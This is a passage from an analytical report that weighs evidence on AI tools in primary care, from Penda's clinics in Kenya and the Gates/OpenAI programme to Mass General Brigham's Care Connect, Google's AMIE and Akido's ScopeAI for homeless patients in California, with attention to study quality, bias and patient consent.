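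Penda may also have had less room to improve than most clinics, because it already audited its officers' work and gave them regular feedback. Agweyu and colleagues think AI Consult might do more good in poorer clinics. This is plausible, but the tool needs an electronic record that officers fill in during the visit, which those clinics may not have. Even Penda had to coach officers who were used to writing their notes afterwards.

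### AI without the clinical officer

The trial did not test whether the software works without a clinical officer or whether AI could help more people get care. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the tool did not free officers to see more patients. AI Consult therefore addresses deaths among people who receive poor care, not among people who never receive any.

Jonathan Chen, a Stanford professor who was not involved in the trial, told NPR that AI may have the most impact on access to care. He suggested that AI could save time by drafting notes, or even deal with patients itself. Two 2026 studies from Rwanda and Pakistan compare clinicians with LLMs working alone, but neither involved treating real patients.

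In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) asked 101 community health workers in Rwanda to record questions based on typical cases. These workers have limited clinical training and are often the first people villagers turn to. They follow a fixed decision tree that may not cover unusual cases, according to *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, a plan for a follow-up field study.

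The workers recorded 7,143 questions in Kinyarwanda, the national language, and nurses accepted 5,609 of them. Rwandan GPs and nurses wrote answers, and so did five LLMs. Experts then scored a sample of 506 questions on 11 measures, such as safety-related omissions and understanding of the local context. Google's Gemini-2 and OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged the highest scores, at 4.49 and 4.48 out of 5. All five models scored higher than the clinicians, and Gemini-2 scored an average of 0.83 points higher than the GPs. When the researchers questioned four of the models in Kinyarwanda, scores fell by an average of 0.15 points but stayed above the clinicians'. An answer cost $5.43 from a GP, $3.80 from a nurse and less than half a cent from an LLM.

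The gap is partly due to the clinicians' short answers, which lost marks mainly for leaving out important information. A GP on the phone would have had a chance to add it. The nurses had also rejected the 1,534 recordings that were inaudible, were badly structured or lacked information, but a real advice service would receive many such questions. Rutunda and colleagues point out that checking the answers could be expensive. If each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers asked one question every working day, having experts assess the answers would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of what the study paid per assessment.

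The Pakistani trial comes closer to testing whether the clinician adds anything. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues trained doctors for 20 hours in using LLMs, including how to recognise the models' mistakes. They then gave a randomly chosen group access to GPT-4o while all the doctors worked through up to six written cases in 75 minutes. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports results for the 58 who finished. Doctors with GPT-4o scored 71.4% for diagnostic reasoning, against 42.6% for those with only conventional resources, and took about as long per case. GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the doctors using it.

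On these written cases, the AI did better on average by itself than with a doctor. However, doctors did better than the AI in 31% of cases, according to LUMS, the Lahore university where Qazi works. Qazi said these cases involved warning signs and contextual factors that the AI seemed to have missed. A service for people with no doctor would have to handle such cases well, because nobody else would notice the warning signs. The written cases also came with the facts already gathered. The Pakistani result is therefore a good reason for doctors to consult an LLM and take its answers more seriously, but only weak evidence for leaving the doctor out.

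### The Gates Foundation and OpenAI programme

In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a programme to bring AI to 1,000 African primary care clinics and the communities around them by 2028. OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) puts their contribution at $50 million in funding, technology and technical support. The programme is starting in Rwanda, where Babylon's service closed in 2023. According to GeekWire, the tools will help health workers with patient intake, triage, follow-up and referrals, and are meant to support rather than replace them.

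The budget comes to $50,000 per clinic. Penda's clinics average about 25,000 visits a year, so at 4 cents a visit GPT-4o would cost such a clinic about $1,000 annually. Most of the money could therefore go to the other things a tool needs, such as electronic records and training, and Penda's experience suggests that it should. But some of the $50 million is technology and advice, so the clinics will receive less than the full amount in cash.

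The two organisations announced the programme five weeks after Agweyu and colleagues submitted their trial to *Nature Medicine*, and months before the journal published it. The case for going ahead anyway is that waiting also does harm. On a visit to Rwanda in July 2026, Bill Gates argued that bringing AI to Africa only after richer countries have benefited would deepen health inequality (allAfrica, *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap*, 2026).

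Most African clinicians who have commented are interested in the technology, but they differ on how quickly to adopt it. All 36 Penda officers with AI Consult who answered an anonymous survey said it improved their care, though 21 others did not respond. Njeri told NPR that the advice is useful about half the time and seldom wrong. Nicholas Okumu, a surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, agrees in *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* (2026) that AI could help clinics like these, but warns that "premature celebration" of the 2025 results could keep it from reaching its potential. He also told NPR that even approved AI can cause harm and needs continuing oversight. Kenya's medical device regulator had decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, so oversight depends largely on Penda.

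The larger risk of entrenchment comes from the funding around the programme, which began about a year after the US government shut down its aid agency, USAID (Adegoke, 2026, *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*). AI Consult can improve an officer's notes for 4 cents, but the officer's salary still has to be funded. In September 2026 the Gates Foundation committed at least $1 billion over two years to AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers. Its chief executive, Mark Suzman, said that efficiencies from AI cannot make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health (Bishop, 2026, *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*).

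## Mass General Brigham's Care Connect: an AI interview before a remote doctor

Mass General Brigham, the largest hospital system in Massachusetts, runs a service called Care Connect, in which an AI chat interviews the patient before a doctor on a video call decides what to do. Penda's software, by contrast, checks what a clinical officer has already found out. Care Connect is for people with health insurance, in a state known for its hospitals.

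### Patients who lost their doctor

In 2025 about 15,000 people who had once had a primary care provider at Mass General Brigham no longer did, and the number grew as doctors left for rival networks. One of them was Tammy MacDonald, the woman in Bebinger's NPR report, whose doctor died suddenly in August. According to KFF Health News' *Your Next Primary Care Doctor Could Be Online Only*, she needed more blood pressure medicine and a follow-up appointment after a breast cancer scare, and called ten practices near her home. None was taking new patients, though a few said a doctor could see her in a year and a half or two years. Rocco Giuliano, whose doctor had left, also faced a wait of up to two years while his blood pressure medicine ran low, according to CBS News' *Can't find a doctor?*.

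Both could have gone to a walk-in clinic to have a sore throat examined, but they had no doctor to renew prescriptions and keep track of a long-term condition. The argument that AI is better than no visit is therefore strongest for Care Connect's patients with long-term conditions. However, the published research on its software covers only short-term complaints such as coughs and urinary infections.

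### A visit through the app

Mass General Brigham launched Care Connect in September 2025 with K Health, a New York company that makes the software. MacDonald learned of it from a link to the app at the bottom of a letter telling her that no primary care provider in the network was taking new patients in person.

One Care Connect patient spent about ten minutes telling the AI chat why she wanted a doctor. The software then sent a summary and a suggested diagnosis and treatment plan to a primary care doctor, who saw her by video a day or two later. Another patient, Giuliano, spoke to a doctor within a day and got his prescriptions refilled.

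Helen Ireland, the doctor who manages the programme, says doctors still make all decisions about patients' care. But the software has some influence over where patients go. MacDonald, for example, dealt only with the chatbot before going to a travel clinic for vaccinations.

Patients may not notice the software. Giuliano told CBS News he hadn't known AI was involved. Ron Walls, the hospital system's chief operating officer, presented this as a strength in Becker's Hospital Review's *Can AI fix primary care?*, saying "you would never know you're not talking to a person". But patients who don't know that software wrote the summary have less reason to check that the doctor has understood them correctly.

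The service treats common urgent complaints such as colds, rashes and sprains. According to Mass General Brigham's *24/7 Virtual Primary Care*, it also handles asthma, type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure, obesity, anxiety and depression, and offers annual check-ups. Patients can use it once or choose a remote doctor as their permanent primary care provider. It does not take emergencies or people who need a physical examination, and it sends patients to the network's own clinics for tests and scans. So a remote doctor could arrange a scan for MacDonald after her cancer scare but could not examine her.

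Steven Lin, chief of primary care at Stanford's medical school, thinks this range is too wide. He told KFF Health News that the tool is safest for immediate problems, and that people with several chronic conditions, or with heart disease or cancer, do best with a person who sees them regularly. K Health says its care is also safe for patients with complex chronic illness, and that many of them have nowhere else to go but an emergency room.

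### How many patients the doctors see

Care Connect started with 12 doctors, who log in from around the US and cover all hours of the week. By mid-December 2025 each was seeing 40 to 50 patients a day. Video visits in a Los Angeles service that uses K Health's software averaged 17.7 minutes. At that length, 40 to 50 visits would take 12 to 15 hours, so Care Connect's doctors must either work very long shifts or, more probably, spend less time with each patient.

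Babylon's doctors saw fewer patients per shift than ordinary GPs, and AI Consult did not shorten visits in Nairobi. The Boston figure is better evidence that AI can help a doctor see more patients, but it is still weak, because colds and refills are quick with or without software and nobody has published a comparison. The speed also makes the doctor's check less reassuring, since someone seeing 45 patients a day has little time to ask about what the chat left out.

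Walls told Becker's Hospital Review that the system would judge the service by whether more patients have a primary care provider and whether people with conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure do better. No results on either measure appear to be public. If a remote doctor counts as a provider, the service could meet the first measure without any of the 15,000 finding a doctor they can visit.

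### The Cedars-Sinai study

The best evidence on K Health's software comes from that Los Angeles service, which the hospital Cedars-Sinai runs as a joint venture with the company. Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, studied the service's visits between 12 June and 14 July 2024. Patients answered about 25 questions in five minutes. The software combined the answers with the patient's medical record and suggested diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and referrals. Doctors could see the suggestions during the video call, but only by scrolling down, and nobody recorded which doctors did.

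Of the 1,023 visits in the period, Zeltzer and colleagues kept the 733 for respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye or dental symptoms, which earlier work had found the software handled well. They then excluded 94 visits with incomplete records, 133 in which the software had withheld its advice, and 45 in which the clinician was not a physician. The software and the doctor agreed on every part of the diagnosis and plan in 262 (57%) of the remaining 461 visits.

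Experienced physicians then rated both sets of decisions for all 199 visits with a disagreement and a random sample of 85 others. The researchers weighted the ratings to represent all 461 visits.

| Rating | Software's recommendations | Doctors' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Reasonable | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Inadequate | 11.1% | 16.1% |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |

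The software's advice was better in 20.8% of visits, the doctor's was better in 11.3%, and the two were equal in the rest. Doctors more often skipped a test, gave antibiotics for a virus or failed to send someone for an in-person examination. The software sent too many people to the emergency room and could not adjust when a patient's story changed on the call, as when one patient contradicted an earlier answer about being short of breath. Joshua Pevnick, one of the study's senior authors, said in Cedars-Sinai's *Artificial Intelligence Has Potential to Aid Physician Decisions During Virtual Urgent Care* (2025) that doctors were better at drawing out a fuller history.

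For urinary symptoms, about a fifth of the visits, the software's advice was better in 40.8% and the doctor's in 9.2%. For respiratory symptoms, which made up most of the visits, the figures were 15.9% and 11.7%. By these numbers, urinary complaints account for nearly two-thirds of the software's net advantage. Pevnick singled out its success in suggesting a urine culture before antibiotics when the infection might be resistant. A simple reminder on the doctor's screen might achieve much of this benefit.

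The raters knew which decisions came from the software. K Health paid for the study, and its employees took part in the rating. Arman Shahriar, a hospital doctor in Chicago, writes in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* that in more than half of the visits with a disagreement, the first two raters were so far apart that the case needed a third. That is a high rate for coughs and bladder infections. The raters read transcripts instead of watching the calls, so they could not judge what a doctor had seen on the screen. Nobody followed up with the patients to see whether they got better.

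The 133 visits without advice matter most for a patient who has no doctor. The software is designed to withhold advice when it cannot determine with confidence whether someone needs an emergency room, and to suggest only that the doctor consider sending the patient there. This is sensible in a service with a doctor on every call, but it happened in about one in five visits with complete records, even though the researchers had chosen the simplest complaints. The software's good ratings therefore leave out the patients for whom a wrong decision would be most dangerous, and a doctor had to decide what those patients needed.

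The version in the study was a set of smaller models, not an LLM. K Health trained them on a telehealth clinic's records and added rules from medical guidelines. The company has since introduced an LLM-style product called PatientGPT, and the 2024 results may not apply to it.

### AMIE with real patients

Google has tested an LLM in the same role, interviewing patients before they see a doctor. Its system, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), had matched or beaten primary care doctors in earlier studies with actors playing patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with real patients at a large Boston primary care practice between April and November 2025. The researchers came from Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, which runs the practice.

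One hundred adults completed a typed interview with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE asked about the problem, gave a summary for the patient to correct, and then listed possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary. A physician watched every chat live through a shared screen, ready to stop it if a patient seemed at risk.

None of the supervising physicians had to stop a chat, but they spoke to patients about three of them: to rule out a possible emergency, to explain when to seek emergency care, and to correct AMIE's mistake about the date of an operation. Two other chats ended because the patient's real concern, a pregnancy in one case and a mental health problem in the other, was outside the study's limits. The clinic's records gave a different reason for both visits, so the interviews brought out concerns that the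 booking process had missed.

Eight weeks later, three doctors worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records, without seeing AMIE's answers. For the 98 patients who had kept their appointments, AMIE's first guess was right in 56% of cases, its first three included the diagnosis in 75%, and its full list of up to seven included it in 90%. These are good results for a chat with no physical examination and no access to the patient's records. However, no test had confirmed the diagnosis for 52 of the 98, so the standard was largely the clinician's own opinion. Most of the clinicians had read AMIE's list before forming that opinion, which may have raised the agreement.

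Physicians who didn't know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans about as good and as safe as the clinicians'. They rated the clinicians' plans more practical and better value for money. Brodeur and colleagues think AMIE had longer lists of possible diseases, and so more tests to order, because it didn't have an examination or the patient's records.

The practice had screened out emergencies, mental health complaints and known pregnancies. All the patients spoke English, already belonged to the practice and had a laptop or desktop computer. They were younger than the clinic's usual urgent patients, over half of whom were past 60. The supervisors noticed that older people typed slowly and had longer lists of medicines. As with Babylon, the people easiest to serve were over-represented. One physician supervised each chat and another clinician saw the patient afterwards, so the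 trial could not show that an AI interview saves doctors' time.

Clinicians who had read the material called it helpful in 75% of cases. But neither AMIE's study nor the one at Cedars-Sinai had a group of patients whose doctors worked without the AI. The two studies are fairly good evidence that software can interview a patient with a common complaint and produce a sensible list of diagnoses, but they provide almost no evidence on whether the interview improves the doctor's decision, as Care Connect needs it to.

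### Software or more doctors

Some of Care Connect's sharpest critics are Mass General Brigham's own primary care doctors. About 250 of them could vote on joining a union in May 2025, and they voted 183 to 26 in favor, according to Doctors Council SEIU's *Mass General Brigham Primary Care Physicians Vote to Unionize by Supermajority* (2025). The hospital system disputes which doctors the union may represent. Michael Barnett, one of the doctors involved, called Care Connect "a band-aid for a broken system". Madhuri Rao, who works at one of the system's health centers, told KFF Health News that its leaders put their money into specialties and make no effort to ease the shortage.

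Mass General Brigham's plan for primary care is worth $400 million over five years. Mass General Giving's *Strategic Investment to Shape the Future of Primary Care* (2025) describes more help for practices with very sick or poor patients, rewards for good performance, training, virtual and digital tools, and a new chief of primary care. The total includes the Care Connect contract, but Walls would not tell KFF Health News how much the contract costs. The doctors want more of the money to go to pay and recruitment, and less to AI. In its *State House Briefing*, the union Doctors Council SEIU complained to Massachusetts legislators in February 2026 about the secrecy over the $400 million and how quickly Care Connect was introduced.

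The hospital says the two go together. Walls called Care Connect "one solution among many" and said the investment also helps keep current doctors and recruit new ones. The system has added support staff and given its doctors AI note-taking tools. It has also planned to offer primary care with nurse practitioners and physician associates at 37 clinics in CVS pharmacies, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Mass General Brigham looks to CVS partnership for primary care push*. Ireland said in-person care remains important and most patients still have it.

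The shortage is small enough that a large hospital system could plausibly have hired enough clinicians to fix it, which gives the critics a good argument. At the ratio of 2,000 people per clinician that NACHC uses, 15,000 patients need seven or eight full-time clinicians, and at HRSA's looser ratio they need four or five. Care Connect began with 12. The actual need would be higher, because doctors at teaching hospitals often see patients for only part of the week, and Care Connect also takes patients from outside the 15,000. Some of the shortage arose because the system's own doctors left for competitors.

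But a remote service can hire doctors from anywhere in the country, not just Boston. A doctor in another state may be willing to see Massachusetts patients from home but not to move there for a job that pays, on average, 30 to 50% less than a specialist's. If so, Care Connect recruited doctors whom a pay rise might not have attracted. It did not increase the number of doctors nationally, though, and some may have given up patients elsewhere to join. In *Resuscitating Primary Care*, Bodenheimer, Salmi and colleagues (2026) argue that the US should pursue more money and clinicians but is unlikely to close the gap with these alone. They propose an AI "coach" working alongside the patient and the clinician.

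Rao's complaint about specialties has some support. Mass General Brigham is investing about $400 million in cancer care over four years and about the same in primary care over five, so it is spending more new money per year on one specialty than on all of primary care. These sums come on top of ordinary budgets, which may be divided differently. The doctors would themselves benefit from higher pay. They also fear that their work will train their replacements. Rao raised this about a note-taking tool, not Care Connect, but the fear is reasonable. Ran Shaul, a co-founder of K Health, said in Cedars-Sinai's announcement that the way to reach a doctor's accuracy is to train AI on clinical notes and let it keep learning from clinicians' daily work.

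Whether Care Connect will displace in-person care depends partly on the hospital's finances. *Mass General Brigham cuts jobs impacting clinical, operational programs* (Landi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the system was more than $300 million behind its budget for the year and had begun cutting jobs in clinical and operational programmes. It is unclear whether any of these jobs were in primary care. Financial pressure will make a remote service whose doctors each see 45 patients a day look attractive, even to managers who meant it as a stopgap. The hospital could answer much of the criticism by publishing what Care Connect costs, how many in-person doctors the hospital has gained and lost, and how many of the 15,000 now have an in-person doctor.

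### The spread to other insured patients

K Health's other partners include the Mayo Clinic and health systems in New Jersey and the Carolinas. KFF Health News counted six partners at the end of 2025, and K Health's *AI-Enabled Care, Built for Leading Health Systems* lists ten. Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut began a similar service in April 2025 and recorded nearly 30,000 visits by the end of that year (Cheney, 2025, *Hartford HealthCare Sees Positive Results from AI-Enabled Virtual Care Service*).

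Tampa General Hospital in Florida plans to start an AI-enabled virtual primary care service in early 2027, open from 9 a.m. to 7 p.m. every day. *Health systems turn to AI-enabled virtual primary care to close access gaps* (Shryock, 2026) reports that the doctors will belong to the hospital's own medical group, so that patients can keep seeing someone who knows them. This is closer to ordinary primary care than an app staffed from around the country, and it addresses part of Lin's objection. Primary care is in short supply in all or part of 66 of Florida's 67 counties.

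In November 2026 Oura, which sells rings that track heart rate and breathing, announced that it would pay $625 million for Counsel Health, an AI-based primary care company. *AI is coming for primary care* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) describes an industry that expects AI either to let each doctor manage more patients or to replace doctors altogether. One executive from a wearables company spoke of "completely autonomous self-driving doctors". Oura's customers choose to buy a ring to monitor their health, so they are probably not the people with the least access to care.

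Health systems also offer AI-first care to people who aren't poor. Its early users in Boston include a privately insured woman who could have waited for something better, and her version includes a call with a doctor. Companies such as Akido Labs are selling other versions for patients on Medicaid. Patients still need insurance to use Care Connect. Mass General Brigham planned to open it to every insured resident of Massachusetts and New Hampshire by February 2026. Few people in Massachusetts are uninsured, but many more are in Florida. An uninsured person in Boston who ran out of blood pressure tablets, as MacDonald did, would have to try a community health center or an emergency room.

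## Akido Labs: medical assistants and AI for low-income patients in California

Akido Labs, a Los Angeles company, also puts an AI interview ahead of the doctor, but its patients are poorer than Care Connect's and some never speak to the doctor. A medical assistant or outreach worker sees them with the company's software, ScopeAI, and a doctor checks the result afterwards. Many of the patients are on Medi-Cal, and several thousand are homeless. (The company dropped "Labs" from its name in July 2026.)

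### How a visit works

LAist's *Can AI help make unhoused Californians healthier?* (2026) describes a visit in an encampment or shelter. The outreach worker carries a tablet or laptop, and ScopeAI records and transcribes the conversation and suggests new questions as the patient answers. When it has enough information, it proposes diagnoses, tests and prescriptions. A doctor reviews these remotely, usually the same day, and approves them, changes them or, in a complex case, arranges to see the patient. In a demonstration with an imaginary 56-year-old woman who had trouble breathing, the software suggested a diagnosis of chronic lung disease and proposed a chest X-ray, a breathing test and an inhaler.

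The workers need no medical training, and one doctor can oversee a whole team. Jared Goodner, Akido's chief technology officer, told MIT Technology Review in 2025 that the company was focusing on how to "pull the doctor out of the visit". Fierce Healthcare's *Akido Labs, partners launch AI-powered street medicine program in Bay Area* reports that the software also gives reasons for each recommendation. These reasons help the doctor check the software's logic, but not whether the worker missed something.

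Some Akido doctors use ScopeAI themselves. Jocelyn Dee, who treats homeless patients with no medical chart, said in MedTech Spectrum's *Akido Builds AI-Native Health System Across 100 US Clinics* that it "gets me to the real issue fast". Used this way, ScopeAI supports doctors' decisions, much like Penda's tool in Nairobi. The dispute over Akido is about the visits with no doctor present.

### Who the patients are and who pays

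Akido's street teams started using ScopeAI in Los Angeles County in 2023, and the programme there now serves about 6,000 homeless people. The company also uses ScopeAI in encampments in Kern County, in clinics in California and Rhode Island, and for ride-share drivers in New York. It planned to expand to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2026 with the nonprofits Five Keys, which runs homeless shelters, and Reimagine Freedom, which serves women and girls who are or have been in jail or prison. Healthcare Innovation's *AI-Based Platform Supports Community Health Workers in Street Medicine Program* (2026) reports that the partners were preparing for up to 10,000 patients.

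California does not allow medical assistants to diagnose or prescribe. Akido therefore has a licensed provider approve every recommendation, according to the announcement by Future Communities Institute (2026), the nonprofit that coordinates the Bay Area programme.

Medi-Cal pays for all of the street care. In November 2022 the state told Medi-Cal's insurers how to cover street medicine and expanded who can be the primary care provider for people living outdoors, according to the California Health Care Foundation (CHCF). The San Francisco broadcaster KQED reported that street teams, which had mostly been run by volunteers and charities, could now manage their patients' Medi-Cal benefits. The change was part of CalAIM, a reform of Medi-Cal that also pays for case management.

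MIT Technology Review reported that Medi-Cal lets a doctor approve ScopeAI's recommendations without speaking to the patient, while many other insurers require a conversation. These billing rules were not about AI, but they help make poor patients the ones who get visits without a doctor.

### The company's figures

Akido says ScopeAI includes the right diagnosis in its top three suggestions 99% of the time. In 2025 it told MIT Technology Review that its standard was at least 92%, measured on past cases. Neither report explains how the company determined the right diagnosis. If it relied on a doctor who had already read the software's suggestions, a high score was almost certain. Google's AMIE reached 75% on a similar measure with real patients in Boston, so Akido probably had an easier test or easier cases. Pennic (2026), in *Akido Unveils First AI-Native Health System Powered by ScopeAI*,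 reports that the company has also tested the software on 203,000 real visits using its own benchmark, but gives no score.

Akido's figures for speed also vary. Karthik Murali, who runs its programmes for poor patients, said each street doctor used to look after about 200 patients and now looks after about 350. Matt Siegler, the chief network officer, told Healthcare Innovation that doctors were seeing 2.5 to 3 times as many patients as before. He also said patients average 2.2 visits a month. At that rate, 350 patients make 770 visits a month, or about 35 each working day for a doctor who reviews them all.

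The most believable benefit is faster treatment for opioid addiction. About eight in ten of the street patients have a substance use disorder, and Akido says it can start them on medication within four hours of first contact, though Siegler gave a figure of about 24 hours for getting a prescription. Getting an appointment elsewhere can take days or weeks, and the medication substantially reduces deaths. The patient usually knows what the problem is, so speed matters more than diagnostic skill. In the earlier break-even calculation, Akido raises the share of sick people who get treated because it brings the treatment to them. An outreach worker with a phone link to a doctor might achieve much of this without ScopeAI.

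Akido reported a 40% drop in emergency department visits in some areas, and by July 2026 a 55% drop. Neither figure came with a comparison group. People often join a programme when their health is unusually bad, so someone who went to the emergency room six times last year would probably go less often this year even without it. About 30% of patients leave within six months, and a figure based only on those who stay would leave out people who may have done worst.

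Akido also reports a Net Promoter Score of 96. The score is the share of people who rate a service 9 or 10 out of 10 minus the share who rate it 6 or below, so at least 96% of respondents gave a 9 or 10. But high satisfaction doesn't show that diagnoses are accurate, since the Nigerian clinics that missed almost every case of depression had 98% satisfaction.

Akido does not appear to have published a study comparing the health of its ScopeAI patients with that of similar patients who saw a doctor. Future Communities Institute called the model "proven" in January 2026, while the institute was still designing the framework for evaluating it. Akido's investors include a fund called Future Communities Capital, according to Healthcare Innovation's *A Growing Akido Calls Itself 'First AI-Native Health System' in U.S.* If the fund and the institute are connected, someone more independent will need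 to do the evaluation.

### Whether the patients would otherwise see nobody

Prashant Samant, Akido's chief executive, defends the model by saying that "the clinicians we'd need simply aren't available". Siegler argues that other companies have the technology but "don't want to deploy it for this population". Steve Good, who heads Five Keys, says some people in its shelters have not seen a doctor for years.

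A survey by the University of California, San Francisco, partly supports them. Only 39% of homeless Californians had a primary care provider, and nearly a quarter had been unable to get medical care they needed in the previous six months. But 39% is a substantial minority, and homeless people can also get care from clinicians on the street. KFF Health News' *A California Medical Group Treats Only Homeless Patients* describes a profitable group of doctors, nurses and social workers who do this work in Los Angeles, though one group does not prove that the whole state has enough willing clinicians. Emma Mayerson, who directs Future Communities Institute, says very few CalAIM services have become both large and financially sustainable.

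Before Akido introduced the AI, each of its doctors looked after about 200 street patients. With the AI, each looks after about 350, so about 150 are new patients and the other 200 would have had Akido's doctor-led care. Suppose a patient gets 1 unit of benefit from the old care, *v* units from the new care, and nothing without Akido. The old arrangement produced 200 units per doctor and the new one produces 350 × *v*, so the new one does more good in total if *v* is above 200/350, or about 0.57. If the 150 new patients would have got care elsewhere worth 0.3 units each, *v* has to be above 0.7.

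AI-led care could easily be 70% as good for opioid treatment and repeat prescriptions, but it is harder to be confident of that for chest pain or a new lump. If *v* is below 1, the first 200 patients also lose something so that the other 150 can gain, and an average would not show this loss.

Brett Feldman, who directs the street medicine team at the University of Southern California (USC), doubts that the model works for homeless people at all. He described a patient with scabies, a skin infestation he usually treats with a wash. The patient had no shower, so Feldman chose tablets, taken in two doses a week apart. He then had to decide whether to hand over the second dose right away, when it might get lost or stolen, send the patient to a pharmacy for it, or try to find the patient a week later. Feldman said that neither an AI nor a doctor who had not met the patient could make that decision.

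Akido could program the software to ask about showers. It is harder to judge whether a particular patient will keep a tablet safe for a week, but an outreach worker who visits every two weeks may know this better than a doctor who has visited once. Feldman's objection therefore applies to remote doctors as much as to AI, and its seriousness depends on whether the doctor considers the worker's opinion.

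### The case against testing AI on poor patients

Leah Goodridge, a tenants' rights lawyer, and Oni Blackstock, a physician who runs the organisation Health Justice, criticised Akido's model in the *Guardian* in January 2026. They argue that homeless and low-income people already face more barriers and worse treatment in health care, and that AI should not be tested on them. They want clinics to decide whether, how and when to use it based on these patients' priorities. They reject the defence that something is better than nothing, because medical AI has a record of doing worse for the groups Akido serves.

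If anything, the phrase "testing grounds" understates the problem with Akido. In a clinical trial, an ethics committee reviews the plan, patients sign a form that explains the risks, and researchers are expected to publish the results. Akido offers its service as ordinary care, so its patients take the risk of an unproven method without these safeguards. That is a reason to study ScopeAI properly, but it doesn't justify withdrawing the tool from someone who needs opioid treatment today.

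### The studies of bias

The best known of the studies that Goodridge and Blackstock rely on is *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), by Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues. The researchers trained image-reading programs on three large collections of chest X-rays and on a combined set, then counted how often each program labelled a sick person's X-ray as showing nothing wrong. This happened more often to Black, Hispanic and female patients and to those on Medicaid, and more often still to people in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. Such false reassurance is the most dangerous kind of error for someone who has struggled to get care at all. The researchers built these programs for the study, so the results do not show how any product on sale performs.

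The problem persists in newer image software. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) examined models that learn from images and text together and found that their rate of missed disease differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

The evidence on breast screening is weaker. LAist cites a 2024 study as showing that AI misdiagnosed breast cancer more often in Black women than in white women. The study used only mammograms from women without cancer, so the errors were false alarms, not missed tumours. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (2026) found a similar pattern among women with a marker clip from an earlier biopsy. White women made up 52.6% of those the program falsely flagged and 65.1% of those it correctly cleared.

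Two other studies suggest otherwise. In *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* (2025), race no longer predicted false alarms after the researchers adjusted for features such as breast density. *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases* (2025) found no significant difference by race, but it included only 202 patients.

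These error rates don't apply to ScopeAI, which works from a conversation, but their underlying cause might. Any program that learns from medical records can learn to repeat doctors' past mistakes, and Akido trained ScopeAI on more than 10 million patient cases. If doctors had overlooked heart disease in women, for example, the records would show fewer women with heart disease than actually had it.

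Tests of LLMs have found a different kind of bias. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Omar and colleagues gave nine LLMs 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's background. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment for patients described as Black or homeless, and advanced scans for those with high incomes. A homeless patient might therefore be more likely to get an unnecessary psychiatric assessment than to be told that nothing is wrong. Bias also varies between models. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (2025) tested three Chinese LLMs, one of which suggested less pain medication for women.

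Human doctors are biased too, so the fair comparison is between ScopeAI and the clinician the patient would otherwise see. Stella Tran, who researches AI companies for an investment fund of the California Health Care Foundation, thinks AI could be less racially biased than doctors, depending on how developers build it. She also warns that a program that is accurate in Los Angeles may be less accurate in the Bay Area. Akido could show whether ScopeAI has these problems by publishing its errors by race, sex, housing status and city.

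### Whether the reviewing doctor catches mistakes

Akido's main safeguard is the doctor who approves each recommendation. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023) suggests that wrong AI results can mislead doctors. Radiologists looked for lung cancer on chest X-rays, and the researchers made the AI wrongly report four of the cancer cases as normal. The radiologists missed 2.7% of these cancers without AI and between 21% and 33% with the false result, depending on how the researchers presented it.

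This was a small pilot, and the researchers had planted the errors. But the radiologists could at least look at the X-ray. An Akido doctor has a record of a conversation that the software steered, and may have 34 others to review that day. A stronger check would be for a doctor to see a random sample of patients in person before reading ScopeAI's suggestions, and then compare the two diagnoses.

### What the patients think, and what their consent is worth

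Public discussion of Akido includes few comments from its homeless patients. LAist quotes executives, partners and critics. Jessica Nowlan, the president of Reimagine Freedom, says that many of the women it serves do not trust the medical system, and that testing of ScopeAI at its Los Angeles clinic was "going really well". Akido has set up an advisory council that includes patient advocates.

*A scoping review examining patient experience* (2024) describes interviews with 11 chronically ill homeless people in another service, an American case management programme. They valued feeling cared for by their case managers and getting help navigating medical and social services. Good argues similarly for ScopeAI, saying that an outreach worker has time to form a bond while a doctor is rushing to the next patient. So patients may care less about the doctor's absence than the critics do, if the worker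 keeps coming back.

A patient with only one treatment option, such as a single available cancer drug, can still give valid consent if they understand what it does and are free to refuse. Both conditions are in doubt at Akido. MIT Technology Review reported that medical assistants told patients an AI would listen and gather information for the doctor, but not that it would suggest diagnoses. California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since 2025, requires clinics to tell patients when generative AI has written a message about their health. The law exempts messages that a licensed provider has reviewed, as happens at Akido.

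Patients may also find it hard to refuse. A shelter resident might worry about losing their bed if they say no to the shelter's medical partner, even if the bed isn't at risk. In an encampment, where Dee says there is "no privacy", someone who doesn't want a company to record them may have to give up the medical visit.

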